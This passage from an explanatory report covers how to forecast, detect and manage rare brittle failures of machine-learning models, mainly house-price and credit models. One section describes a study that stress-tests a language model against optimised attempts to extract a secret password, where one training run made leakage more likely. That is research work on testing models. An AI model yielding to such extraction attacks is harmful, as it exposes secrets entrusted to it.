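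The forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, because checking larger ones would have taken too many resources. The test inputs also came from the same source as the inputs they represented. A lender whose customers change would find it hard to guarantee either condition.

### When the line misses a kind of case

The same method could in principle forecast errors in house prices, with the percentage error as the score. Suppose 1 home in 100 has an error of at least 15% and 1 in 1,000 has an error of at least 20%. The line then forecasts an error of at least 35% for 1 home in a million. But if 1 home in 100,000 is a houseboat and the model misprices every houseboat by 200%, a million homes would include about ten errors of that size. A test set of 1,000 homes has a 99% chance of containing no houseboats, in which case the line is fitted only to other homes.

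Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse this problem mathematically. They show that, for many common distributions of scores, the forecast minus the actual worst score is approximately

noise + curvature − missing kinds

The noise comes from chance in which inputs land in the test set. With ten scores and the usual way of assigning rarities, it tends to make forecasts slightly too high, which is consistent with Jones and colleagues' forecasts being too low only 34% of the time. Curvature, where the scores do not follow a straight line, can push the forecast either way. If the test set lacks a kind of input, the forecast is too low, and the test results do not show by how much.

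Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real users' messages that a dataset had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The method may have worked better for Jones and colleagues because they generated their requests from instructions about specific substances, so the requests were probably more alike than real users' messages.

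### Training models to fail predictably

If a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, a better forecasting method cannot help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. They repeatedly split a large pool of inputs at random into a small set, to stand in for the test set, and a large set, to stand in for real use. They fit the line to the small set, measure its error in forecasting the highest scores in the large set, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

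This kind of training could make a forecast correct by making the model worse. In one run without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the model's highest probability of revealing a secret rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower an input's risk score.

The training method was tested in two artificial settings. In one, a language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the attempts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while the 891 attempts representing real use usually contained at least one. The method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training. Training the model directly to keep the secret, correcting the forecasts afterwards, or doing both reduced it by a factor of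 less than six.

In the other setting, a program had to cross a small grid while avoiding traps, and about 0.15% of the layouts had many traps. Training cut the squared error 14-fold, but training the program simply to perform better cut it 15-fold. When the researchers also corrected the forecasts afterwards, the reductions were 52-fold and 26-fold, respectively. Squared errors make the gains look larger than they are, because a 60-fold cut in squared error is less than an eightfold cut in the typical error, and a 14-fold cut is less than fourfold.

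The gains on real messages were smaller. Training with a gentler version of the method cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 sets of messages. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models with up to 8 billion parameters and tested them only on the kinds of input used in training. A lender would thus need houseboats in its training data to make errors on them predictable. If it had enough of them, it could train the model to price houseboats correctly instead.

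### Importance sampling

Importance sampling includes more of the suspect cases in the test than chance would, then corrects for their number. The tester gives each result a weight:

weight = share of such cases in real use ÷ share of such cases in the test

Suppose houseboats are 1 in 10,000 homes, and a test set contains 1,000 houseboats and 1,000 ordinary homes. Houseboats are 0.0001 of all homes but half of the test set, so each has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. Each ordinary home has a weight of about 2. If the model fails on 400 houseboats and no ordinary homes, the estimated failure rate is 400 × 0.0002 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 25,000. A random test set would need about 75,000 homes for a 95% chance of containing even one such failure.

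The estimate is much less certain than it looks. The test found no failures among 1,000 ordinary homes, but by the rule of three, their failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 75 times the estimate. A single failure among them would have multiplied the estimate by 26. Importance sampling therefore measures failures well only if the developer already knows roughly where they are.

Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even during testing. Re-estimating the prices of past sales harms nobody, but causing such failures in an agent that trades real money would be expensive.

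Targeted tests could still need far fewer trials. Suppose a procedure makes an unsafe model fail 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. By Kaur's calculation, one trial without a failure is then as informative as about 4,400 prompts without a failure would be for distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate. Getting that much information from one trial requires deliberately searching for particular failures.

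## How brittle predictions are found

Before a model is used, its developer can look for failures by testing it on past cases with known answers. Once it is in use, nobody knows the right answer when the model makes an estimate, so any warning has to come from the input, the model's behaviour or the range attached to the estimate.

### Stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues used stress tests to find differences between copies of a model that differed only in their random seeds. They treat each test as a check on a contract, which is an explicit statement of how the model should behave that a test could prove false. They describe stratified, shifted and contrastive tests.

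A stratified test splits an ordinary test set by one feature and measures the error in each part. For a house-price model, the contract might require that no type of property have more than twice the average error. Model A, with an average error of 3.37%, would fail this test because its error is 3% for ordinary homes and 40% for unusual ones. The comparison of Cook County's homes by tenths of value was also a stratified test. A stratified test needs no new data, but it covers only the rare cases already in the test set.

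A shifted test measures a model's average error on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. The developer can alter the inputs, for example by adding surveying mistakes to floor areas, or collect new data from the next county or the year after the training data end. The HELOC test of tabular foundation models was a shifted test in which the share of borrowers who repay changed between groups. Because the result is still an average, a model could pass in the new county and misprice every houseboat there.

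In a contrastive test, a developer takes a single case, changes it in a way that should have a known effect on the right answer, and compares the model's outputs. Swapping the order of two co-borrowers should not change a credit score. Adding $10,000 to an applicant's income should not raise the estimated risk, and adding a second bathroom should not lower a house's estimated price by $50,000. These checks don't require knowing the right price, so a developer with no houseboat sales data can still describe an imaginary houseboat and check whether its estimated price changes sensibly as the floor area grows. However, a model that overprices every houseboat by 200% could pass all of these checks.

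### Hidden subgroups

A stratified test can only split results by a recorded feature, and the feature that matters may be missing from the records. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines this problem. Its clearest example is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, with a ROC-AUC of 0.87. A radiologist sorted the collapsed lungs by whether the X-ray showed a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, and the model scored 0.94 on those with a drain and 0.77 on those without. It therefore did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly measured the model's performance on people whom doctors had already diagnosed.

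House prices may have a similar split. Zillow's estimates are much more accurate for homes on the market than for other homes, probably largely because listed homes have an asking price. Like the drain, an asking price records a judgement somebody has already made. Zillow publishes a separate median error for each group, but a developer who pooled the groups would report an error that was too high for listed homes and too low for the rest.

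Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to look for hidden subgroups. In schema completion, specialists list the subtypes in advance and label every test case. These labels showed that a model that caught 98.1% of hip fractures caught only 90.0% of the subtle ones, though the test set had just 38 of those. But the specialists may leave an important subtype off the list. In error auditing, a person looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern, which is how the radiologist noticed the drains. An auditor can find subtypes that nobody listed, but may overlook one that is too rare to produce many mistakes.

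The remaining option is to let an algorithm sort the cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means clustering, which divides cases into a chosen number of groups with similar features, in this case the numbers the network calculates just before it gives its answer. They then compared a cluster where the model made many mistakes with one where it made few. Among the collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, against 84% in the low-error cluster, so the method came close to separating the images with drains from those without, even though it had no labels for drains. On bone X-rays, the method failed to separate the subtypes. Metal implants, for example, appeared in 29% of the images in one cluster and 26% in the other.

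Researchers now call this kind of search slice discovery, where a slice is a subgroup of the data. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group whose average loss exceeds the overall average by at least a set amount and whose members are as alike as possible. Without the second condition, a search could return all the cases the model got wrong, which wouldn't explain why it failed on them.

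The largest recent test on real medical data is by Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They trained a model to spot enlarged hearts on a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays and searched for weak subgroups among 22,281 test images. The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 groups their method found, compared with 80% to 94% across 17 groups based on recorded features such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray. Its sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts it caught, ranged from 10% to 98% across the discovered groups and from 39% to 60% across the recorded ones. In the group where the model caught only 10% of enlarged hearts, its accuracy was still 89% because few people in that group had one.

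The group with 61% accuracy does not identify a type of patient on whom the model fails. The clustering used the model's predictions as well as the images, and this group consists mostly of hearts the model labeled enlarged. The model caught 98% of the enlarged hearts in the group but correctly cleared only 2% of the normal ones. About 61% of the group had enlarged hearts, so labeling every heart enlarged would also be right about 61% of the time. About 39% of the model's positive predictions in the group were false alarms.

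Two other groups contained many patients with tubes or other support devices, and the records showed little else that distinguished them. Yet the model caught 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. Bissoto and colleagues could not explain the difference and suggest that doctors examine such groups. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), found a subgroup of 738 cases in which a model was right only 5% of the time, while its accuracy in most subgroups was near 90%.

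### Searching tables without being fooled by chance

House and credit data come in tables, so a search can describe a group in words, such as "renters under 25 with two loans". But a table has a huge number of possible groups. If a developer checks 1,000 groups on which a model performs normally, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag about 50 of them.

Small groups are the most likely to perform badly by chance, but *CB-SLICE* (2026) argues for small, uniform groups because a broad one can contain several different failures that need different remedies.

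Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, show that a search for groups on which a model performs badly can return groups that score low by chance. They split 30,000 credit records into four equal parts, for training a model, searching for weak groups, testing whether the groups were real, and measuring the results. A plain search for the groups with the lowest ROC-AUC returned five that averaged 24 people each, close to the minimum of 20. Their scores averaged 0.75 below the overall score, but none of the five passed the significance test. The full method gives more weight to large, balanced groups and keeps only those that pass. Its top five averaged about 1,500 people, and their scores were 0.12 below the overall score.

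But 1,500 people are a fifth of the 7,500 in each part, so this search found moderate weaknesses in large groups rather than severe ones in rare groups. In a separate test on a rare group, Siegl and colleagues reversed the model's scores for 54 of about 12,000 people in census data. The full method put groups that closely matched this one at the top of its list, whereas the plain search missed it. However, the full method succeeded only when it ranked groups by ROC-AUC, and not with the two other measures tested.

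Whether a search can find a group depends on both the size of the group and the size of the error. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, describes a method that makes this easy to see and that also works for models that predict amounts. It sorts the test cases by one feature and keeps a running total of the errors, each measured relative to the average error. If errors don't depend on the feature, the total wanders around zero. If the model overprices large homes, the total drifts away from zero as the sorted list nears them. For a feature that divides the cases into two groups, the largest drift, divided by the amount of drift that chance would produce, is roughly

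p × (1 − p) × gap × √n ÷ s

Here p is the share of cases in the smaller group, gap is the difference between the groups' average errors, n is the number of test cases, and s is the standard deviation of the errors. A value above about 1.36 is significant at the 5% level if the developer tests only one feature.

In one simulation, Debelak used 500 cases and a gap of half a standard deviation. A group of 100 gives 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × √500, or about 1.8, and the method detected the gap 90.8% of the time. A group of 50 gives about 1.0, and the method detected the gap 31.5% of the time. In another simulation, with a gap twice as large and a group of 50, it flagged a problem in 94% of trials. Larger gaps are easier to detect, which helps in finding brittleness because a brittle model's errors on rare cases are by definition far larger than its usual errors. If model A overpriced all 100 unusual homes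 by 40%, a test on 10,000 homes would easily detect the problem, provided some recorded feature marked those homes as unusual.

The same simulations also show how sensitive such tools are to their settings. SliceLine, an established program for finding weak groups, found nothing in any of Debelak's simulations with its default threshold. With a looser threshold and 100 cases, it reported a problem in 94.3% of the simulations where none existed.

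*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes a method for finding the kinds of question a language model gets wrong more often. The method compares error rates between questions that have a property, such as being long, and questions that don't, using a fixed list of properties. It then shuffles the yes and no labels among the questions many times to see how large a difference chance can produce. It confirms a property only if the real difference stands out from the shuffled ones and reappears on questions the method has not used. On 160 questions the researchers wrote, it confirmed that Claude Haiku 4.5 got 65% wrong when the answer took a long chain of lookups and 7.5% wrong otherwise. It confirmed no properties on samples from two public benchmarks.

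The model's errors in the second result may not have been random, because the method could have missed a real difference. Repantis and colleagues simulated tests of the same sizes and found that their method confirmed a real 15-percentage-point difference less than 10% of the time. It confirmed differences about 80% of the time only when they reached 36 to 47 points, depending on the test.

### Fragility certificates

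Cenacchi and colleagues look for confident predictions that depend on very few inputs. For each prediction, their program makes a "counterfactual fragility certificate", which records what happens as the program takes information away.

1. Group the input columns. All columns that come from the same original field form one group. The field "region", for example, may have become a dozen yes-or-no columns, which would all go missing together.
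2. Rank the groups. The program replaces one group at a time with a neutral value, such as the training average, and records how far the margin falls. The margin is the model's lead for its chosen answer over the next-best answer. For a yes-or-no question, it is the logarithm of the odds.
3. Remove the groups cumulatively, most important first, and count the removals until the answer flips.
4. Measure the collapse. After each removal, the program works out what share of the original margin has gone, counting any gain as zero. It then averages these shares, including the zero at the start.
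5. Weaken the groups without removing them, in small steps, and record the lowest severity at which the answer flips.

The last step combines the results into one score:

u = ⅓ × (average collapse + 1 ÷ removals to flip + average of 1 ÷ severity at flip)

score = 1 − e^(−u)

If the answer never flips, the program sets the number of removals to one more than it tried and the severity term to zero. The example below compares two invented loan applicants, with three removals and one way of weakening the groups. The model predicts with 95% confidence that each will repay.

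| | Applicant X | Applicant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at the start | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Margin after one, two and three removals | 1.2, −0.5, −1.0 | 2.7, 2.5, 2.3 |
| Average collapse | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Removals to flip | 2 | 4 (no flip) |
| Severity at flip | 0.5 | no flip |
| Score | 0.66 | 0.11 |

A lender who looked only at the model's confidence would treat the two applicants alike. The certificate shows that X's approval depends on two fields and that a half-strength disturbance is enough to reverse it.

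Cenacchi and colleagues tested the method on seven public datasets and nine types of model. Three datasets concern lending (German credit applicants, credit-card defaults and home-equity credit lines), and the others cover incomes, bank marketing, electricity prices and forest types. They counted a prediction as brittle if the model was at least 90% confident in it and random masking, dropout or noise either flipped it or cut its margin by at least half. The scores did not use these disturbances.

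The certificates' score ranked brittle predictions above the others with a ROC-AUC of 0.915. The best score based only on the model's output, an energy score, got 0.510, about the same as guessing. A reviewer with time to check only a fifth of the confident predictions would catch 88.9% of the brittle ones using the certificates' score (a table in the paper's appendix gives 91.4%), compared with at most 37.4% using confidence or energy scores. Checking a random fifth would catch 20%.

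These comparisons overstate the certificates' advantage. The study counted a case as brittle only if its confidence was at least 90%, which handicaps any rule that flags low confidence. Scores that measure how much each feature matters did better, with ROC-AUCs of up to 0.718. The test also favored the certificates because removing a field is similar to randomly masking it. In a harder test, the researchers removed only fields that really were missing or unavailable in the original data. The certificates' ROC-AUC fell to 0.827, compared with 0.696 for the best alternative.

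Cenacchi and colleagues state several limits of their certificates. A certificate describes the model's behaviour only for the chosen groups, neutral values and disturbances. It can understate fragility when fields overlap, because removing salary, for example, leaves the model with most of the same information if the table also records total income. The neutral values may not describe any real applicant. Removing groups in a fixed order can miss a smaller set of removals that flips the prediction, and an exhaustive search found such a set in 9.2% of 2,048 cases. They also say that using certificates in practice requires comparing them with records of real data failures.

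The certificates also do not measure accuracy on rare cases, so a prediction can be stable and wrong. If a model treats a houseboat as a small flat, every field may support the same wrong price, so removing two or three would barely change it. The method also works only for answers that can flip, so it does not apply directly to prices. A developer could count the removals needed to move a price by 10%, but the study did not test this.

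### Confidence and disagreement

The simplest way to spot a brittle prediction during use is to check the model's confidence, but confidence is least dependable on unfamiliar cases, where a warning matters most. Wang, Lenihan and Wang (2025), in *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization*, explain one reason. A classifier's probabilities have to add up to 100%, so if an unfamiliar input resembles nothing in most of the categories, the model gives those categories almost no probability and the remaining category gets a high probability by default.

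A house-price model usually returns a single number with no probability, but its developer can train several copies with different random seeds and compare their estimates. If ten copies price a terraced house between $298,000 and $305,000 and a houseboat between $210,000 and $390,000, the houseboat estimate is worth checking. D'Amour and colleagues note that averaging many such copies is an effective way to detect out-of-distribution inputs and lower confidence on them. The method misses errors that all the copies share. Ten random forests trained on homes that sold for up to $2 million would all price the $9 million mansion below $2 million, and might agree closely.

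Signals inside a model may also help identify brittle predictions. In *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026), Hu and Ghelichi, who work in risk management at TD Bank in Toronto, studied how TabPFN arranges the rows of a table internally. On artificial data, the rows split into more short-lived clusters when the task was harder. Across 45 runs, the number of these clusters had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the gap between the model's confidence and the true probability. The measure rates a whole table, though, so a lender could use it to identify a difficult dataset but not the applicants the model has misjudged.

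### Distance from the training data

An out-of-distribution detector ignores the model's answer and asks how far the input is from the training data. Checking each feature separately would miss an odd combination, like the home with six bedrooms and 70 square metres. A standard distance measure allows for the fact that features tend to move together. For two features, each measured in standard deviations from its average (x and y) and with correlation r,

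distance = √[(x² − 2rxy + y²) ÷ (1 − r²)]

If the number of bedrooms and floor area have a correlation of 0.8, a large house that is 2 standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the mean. A home 2 standard deviations above average on bedrooms and 1 below on floor area has a distance of 4.8, though neither of its values is more extreme than the large house's.

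*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes detectors of this type as effective on stark outliers but weak on subtle changes that still make a model less accurate, such as small differences in how a hospital takes its images. Distance from the training data is also only a proxy for error. A house with a very unusual garden may be far from the data but still easy to price. An ordinary-looking house close to the data may be impossible to price without a survey because its land is contaminated.

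### Conformal prediction

A range around each estimate is a more useful warning, because it is in the same units as the money at risk. Conformal prediction produces such ranges with a mathematical guarantee, whatever the model. Suppose a developer sets aside 999 past sales that the model was not trained on, called the calibration set, and calculates the model's percentage error on each. The developer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 900th, say 8%. Every new estimate then gets a range of plus or minus 8%.

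If the new home comes from the same pool as the 999, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 900th smallest error is therefore 900 in 1,000, or 90%. This holds even if the model is poor or the errors don't follow a bell curve, though a poor model gives wide ranges.

But the 90% is an average over all homes, so conformal prediction can hide a rare failure just as an average error can. Suppose 95% of homes are common cases, whose ranges contain the true price 94% of the time, and 5% are rare cases, whose ranges contain it only 14% of the time. The overall coverage is

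0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 14% = 89.3% + 0.7% = 90%

The guarantee holds exactly, but the range is wrong for six in every seven rare homes. Owners of those homes may be worse off than with no range, because a narrow range makes it look as if somebody has checked the estimate.

One remedy is to calibrate each group separately. A developer who ranks only the errors on houseboats can set a range that covers 90% of houseboats. This takes at least nine houseboats in the calibration set. With nine, the range has to be as wide as the largest error, which a tenth error will exceed one time in ten. With eight, even the largest error gives only 89% coverage. If the largest of the nine errors is 60%, every houseboat gets a range of plus or minus 60%, so the owner can at least see that the model's estimates for houseboats are very uncertain.

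Separate calibration works only for groups that the developer can name and has data on. Nobody can guarantee a useful range for every kind of home, because the calibration errors contain no information about kinds they do not include. The developer can also vary the width by home, dividing each calibration error by the model's estimate of how difficult that home is to value. The 90% average still holds, and unusual homes get wider ranges if their estimated difficulty is high, which it may not be with a brittle model.

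Prom, a tool by Wang and colleagues, instead selects calibration cases that resemble the new input and gives the closest ones the most weight. A warning about a houseboat would then depend mainly on the homes most like it. But choosing calibration cases based on the input weakens the guarantee, because the new error is no longer equally likely to have any rank. Prom uses the comparison to judge whether a prediction is trustworthy, not to report a range, and several scoring rules vote on the result.

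The researchers tested Prom on 13 models for five programming tasks, such as finding bugs and choosing which processor should run a program. Prom flagged an average of 96% of the wrong predictions and wrongly flagged fewer than 14% of the right ones. Errors were common in these tests because the models were working on unfamiliar code. If a house-price model were badly wrong on only 1% of 10,000 homes, a detector with a 96% hit rate and a 14% false-alarm rate would flag 96 of the 100 bad estimates along with 1,386 good ones, so only about one flag in 15 would be right.

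### Checking against later results

Monitoring compares a model's estimates with real outcomes once they are known. Wang and colleagues trained one security-bug detector on bugs from 2012 to 2014. It scored above 0.8 out of 1 on code from the same period but below 0.3 on some later code. Regular checks would reveal a decline that large.

Monitoring finds rare failures more slowly than common ones. If ranges that should contain 90% of prices contained only 80% of the last 500, the shortfall would be about seven times what chance would normally produce. But if five of those 500 homes were houseboats and the ranges missed all five, coverage would fall by less than one percentage point, and only someone who counted houseboats separately would notice.

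Some outcomes become known only years later, or never. A sale price may be available within months, but a mortgage can default ten years after approval. A lender also doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so monitoring cannot show which of them the model wrongly rejected.

### Whether a search finds only what someone expected

Stress tests mostly find the kinds of failure that the developer thought to look for, since the developer chooses the feature to split by, the shift to simulate or the change to make. The same limit applies to the certificates, which test a fixed list of disturbances, and to the method of Repantis and colleagues, which tests a fixed list of properties.

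The objection is weaker against automatic searches. The clustering program needed no prior information about chest drains, and Bissoto and colleagues found groups with large differences in results that their records could not explain. Distance measures and conformal prediction also need no theory of how a model might fail. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) argues for such methods in medicine on the grounds that important failures do not always match the information that developers have recorded.

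Still, the failures an automatic search finds depend on the features it uses. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* notes that networks learn in training to ignore details that seem irrelevant to their task. Clustering on a network's own features may therefore miss failures that those details would reveal. Bissoto and colleagues partly avoided this problem by taking their features from a separate, general-purpose model.

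Brittle predictions are harder to find in tables of house sales than in photographs, because a table contains only the details that someone recorded. If no column records whether a home floats, a houseboat of 50 square metres can have the same row as a small flat on the same street. Every copy of the model that the developer trains will then give both homes the same price. A distance detector will rate the houseboat as ordinary, a certificate will be the same for both homes, and the developer cannot calibrate houseboats separately without knowing which sales were houseboats. An auditor who visited the homes with the largest errors would spot the problem quickly, but only if at least one houseboat had already been sold.

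## Why errors in money estimates do not average out

Some brittle predictions will get past all of these checks. A business that uses thousands of estimates may not mind, because if its model values one home too high and another too low, the errors offset each other in the total. Similarly, an insurer can't tell whose house will burn down, but with a million policies it can forecast the number of fires quite well.

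The arithmetic behind this averaging defence is sound. Suppose a model's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 20% of a home's value. A 20% error on one home would be ordinary, but the standard deviation of the average error across 10,000 homes would be 20% ÷ √10,000, or 0.2%. On this view, a huge error on one houseboat matters to its owner but hardly at all to a lender with 9,999 other loans.

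The defence has four premises:

- The errors are independent, so an overestimate of one home does not make an overestimate of the next more likely.
- The sums of money are of similar size.
- Overestimates and underestimates cost the same, so one can make up for another.
- Decisions do not depend on the errors.

The last premise fails when a company uses its own estimates to choose what to buy, as Zillow did in its home-buying business, Zillow Offers. The other premises can fail even for a lender that accepts every applicant.

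### Unequal sums

Take the 10,000 homes again. Model A misses by 3% on the 9,900 ordinary homes and by 40% on the 100 unusual ones, while model B misses by 3.4% on all of them. Now suppose the ordinary homes are worth $500,000 each and the unusual ones ten times as much. The error weighted by value is

value-weighted error = sum of (value × percentage error) ÷ sum of values

| | Total value | Model A's errors | Model B's errors |
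|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 ordinary homes | $4.95 billion | $148.5 million | $168.3 million |
| 100 unusual homes | $0.5 billion | $200 million | $17 million |
| All homes | $5.45 billion | $348.5 million | $185.3 million |
| Value-weighted error | | 6.4% | 3.4% |

Model A's average error is 3.37% when every home counts equally, slightly better than model B's. When homes are weighted by value, model A's error rises to 6.4%, and the unusual 1% of homes account for 57% of the total error in money. Model B has the lower value-weighted error once the unusual homes are worth about 8% more than ordinary ones.

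These totals count every error as positive, so they ignore any offsetting. If each of the 100 large errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the rest, the net error would typically be about $20 million, or 0.4% of the total value. Unequal error sizes alone therefore only slightly weaken the argument that errors average out. But if all 100 errors went the same way, the net error would be about $200 million, or 3.7%. A brittle model's errors on one kind of home often do go the same way because they share a cause. For example, the tree model that could return no more than $1.8 million would undervalue every mansion.

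Concentration can also limit the benefit of averaging. If one loan makes up a tenth of the money in a portfolio and the standard deviation of its value is 20%, that loan alone contributes a standard deviation of 2% of the portfolio's total value, however many small loans the portfolio also holds.

Errors can also depend on value. In *Reassessing the Property Tax*, Berry (2019) used millions of American home sales to show that official assessments are typically higher relative to sale price for cheap homes than for expensive ones. This pattern appeared in at least two-thirds of counties. If a model values 5,000 homes worth $200,000 each 10% too high and 5,000 homes worth $1 million each 10% too low, its average percentage error is zero, but its total is $400 million, or 6.7%, too low.

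Chance in sale prices can produce a similar pattern, as in Cook County, but Berry concludes that it can't explain the national result.

### Shared errors

Suppose each error has a standard deviation of σ and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the average error over n loans is then

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the second term under the square root shrinks towards zero but the first doesn't change. A portfolio of 10,000 loans contains nearly 50 million pairs, so a weak correlation between the errors in each pair can outweigh all the individual errors. The table uses σ = 20%.

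| Correlation between errors | 100 loans | 10,000 loans | 1 million loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.01 | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

With a correlation of 0.05, a lender with 10,000 loans has about the same uncertainty as one with 20 independent loans, and making more loans of the same kind barely reduces it.

The 0.05 is an illustration, but a lender can estimate the correlation from its own records. If errors on individual loans are independent and have a standard deviation of 20%, the average errors of groups of 100 loans should have a standard deviation of about 2%. If the lender groups its loans by town and gets 5% instead, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.05 between errors in the same town.

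Errors cluster by neighbourhood partly because prices do. *Fairness Drift* (2026) tracks property assessments in and around Chicago as market prices move away from the assessed values. In the area the paper labels South, the tendency to assess cheaper neighbourhoods more heavily than expensive ones grew quickly after 2017. By 2020 it was almost as strong in the older assessments as in the new ones made that year.

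Correlation between errors is much harder to check when the shared cause is the year. Ten thousand loans from one year give a lender 10,000 observations of borrowers but only one of that year's economy. Cohen, Snow and Szpruch (2023), in *Black-Box Model Risk in Finance*, point out that financial data usually contain only one history and don't show what might have happened instead. They add that models trained to limit overall error may do well in calm markets and badly in volatile ones, even when the training data include some volatile periods. The model is neglecting a rare case, as usual, but here the rare case is a period rather than a single house, so the model can be wrong about most of the portfolio at once.

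Credit models estimate a probability of default, so their errors show up as more or fewer defaults than predicted. If a lender has 10,000 loans that each have a 2% chance of default in a year, and defaults are independent, it should expect about 200 defaults a year, and more than about 233 only one year in a hundred. But if the 2% is an average of nine good years at 1.5% and one bad year at 6.5%, one year in ten will bring about 650 defaults.

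Kündig and Sigrist (2024), in *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk*, studied this clustering in 538,942 American mortgages between 1999 and 2022. A standard model assumes that defaults are independent of one another once it has accounted for features such as the borrower's credit score and local unemployment. Kündig and Sigrist added a hidden factor that raises or lowers the risk of all the loans in an area, and in some versions its effect can change from year to year. The estimated factor was high around New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, in California, Florida, Nevada and Arizona from 2008, and in New York City in 2020. The model that assumed independence gave the lowest estimates of extreme losses before the 2008 financial crisis.

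Allowing for clustering did not reliably fix those estimates. Adding the hidden factor to a linear model made its extreme-loss estimates slightly less accurate on the study's measure. Only the models that combined the hidden factor with boosted trees beat the independent model. The comparison has no boosted-tree model without the hidden factor, so it cannot separate the benefit of the trees from that of modelling the clusters. After defaults jumped in 2020, every model predicted very high extreme losses for 2021, and the models whose hidden factor could change over time overshot the most.

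### Credit models under stress

In 2020, the pandemic put credit models in the same unfamiliar conditions within weeks. All five of Kündig and Sigrist's models became considerably worse at ranking borrowers by risk that year, although they had ranked them well through the 2008 crisis. The researchers think lockdowns caused defaults differently than an ordinary downturn does.

Bank of England researchers Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, surveyed UK banks that August, and about 35% reported that the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse. The survey did not measure how much worse, and the researchers note that traditional models needed recalibrating too. They also warn that if several banks buy the same model from one supplier, its weaknesses could become a risk to the whole system. The correlation in the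 formula would then extend across banks as well as across one bank's loans. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that European banks' use of AI, including for credit scoring, increased strongly between 2023 and 2024.

Investors reported similar problems. Kahn wrote in *This is not a drill* (March 2020) that some AI-driven strategies had done much worse than expected, but gave no figures. Most such trading algorithms were less than five years old, so their training data might not have included the 2008 crisis.

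Other evidence from the pandemic is more favourable. In *Disentangling Liquidity-Constrained from Strategic Default* (2026), a neural network trained on data up to November 2019 to predict defaults on commercial property loans was about as accurate through September 2020 as it had been before the pandemic. A version trained on data up to February 2020 was markedly less accurate. The paper attributes this to a shock that no model could have foreseen, but the first version faced the same shock. The first version's average accuracy may have been higher partly because its test period included three months before the shock.

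*Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025) forecasts the extra interest that companies pay to borrow. Between 2020 and 2022, during China's Covid restrictions, models retrained on a moving six-month window did better than a traditional model based on credit ratings. Frequent retraining may therefore help in a crisis, but a model with smaller errors than its rival can still make them all in the same direction.

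Economic stress might also make models more sensitive to mistakes in their inputs. Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, tested this on 2014 and 2015 loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. Baviskar trained one model on loans made when the stock market was calm and another on loans made when it was volatile, then altered the inputs of 2,000 test loans for each model, searching for the most damaging changes within the same size limit. The ROC-AUC fell by 0.045 for the calm-market model and by 0.088, nearly twice as much, for the volatile-market model.

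This is weak evidence. Before the alterations, both models had a ROC-AUC of 1.0000, a perfect ranking, whereas Kündig and Sigrist's models averaged about 0.77. A perfect score suggests that the inputs contained information recorded after borrowers repaid or defaulted, which a lender would not have when deciding on a loan. Other measures do not support the conclusion either. Accuracy fell by 40 percentage points for the calm model and 38 for the stressed one, and the estimated loss per loan rose by 213% and 198%, respectively. The loss estimates use the models' own default probabilities, so they measure how far the predictions moved, not how much money a lender would have lost.

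*Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi, 2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, has much better data but addresses a different question. It compares Italian banks that used AI in credit scoring with banks that didn't. Nine of 124 banks used AI at the start of 2019, and 14 of 117 did at the end of 2020. The researchers included only firms that borrowed from at least two banks, so they could compare how different banks treated the same firm in the same quarter.

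When the pandemic began, banks without AI scoring increased credit to their long-standing borrowers by 1.36% and cut their interest rates by 0.09 percentage points. Banks with AI scoring did not significantly change their terms. They had offered such borrowers better terms than other banks before the pandemic, but during it the two groups' terms were statistically indistinguishable.

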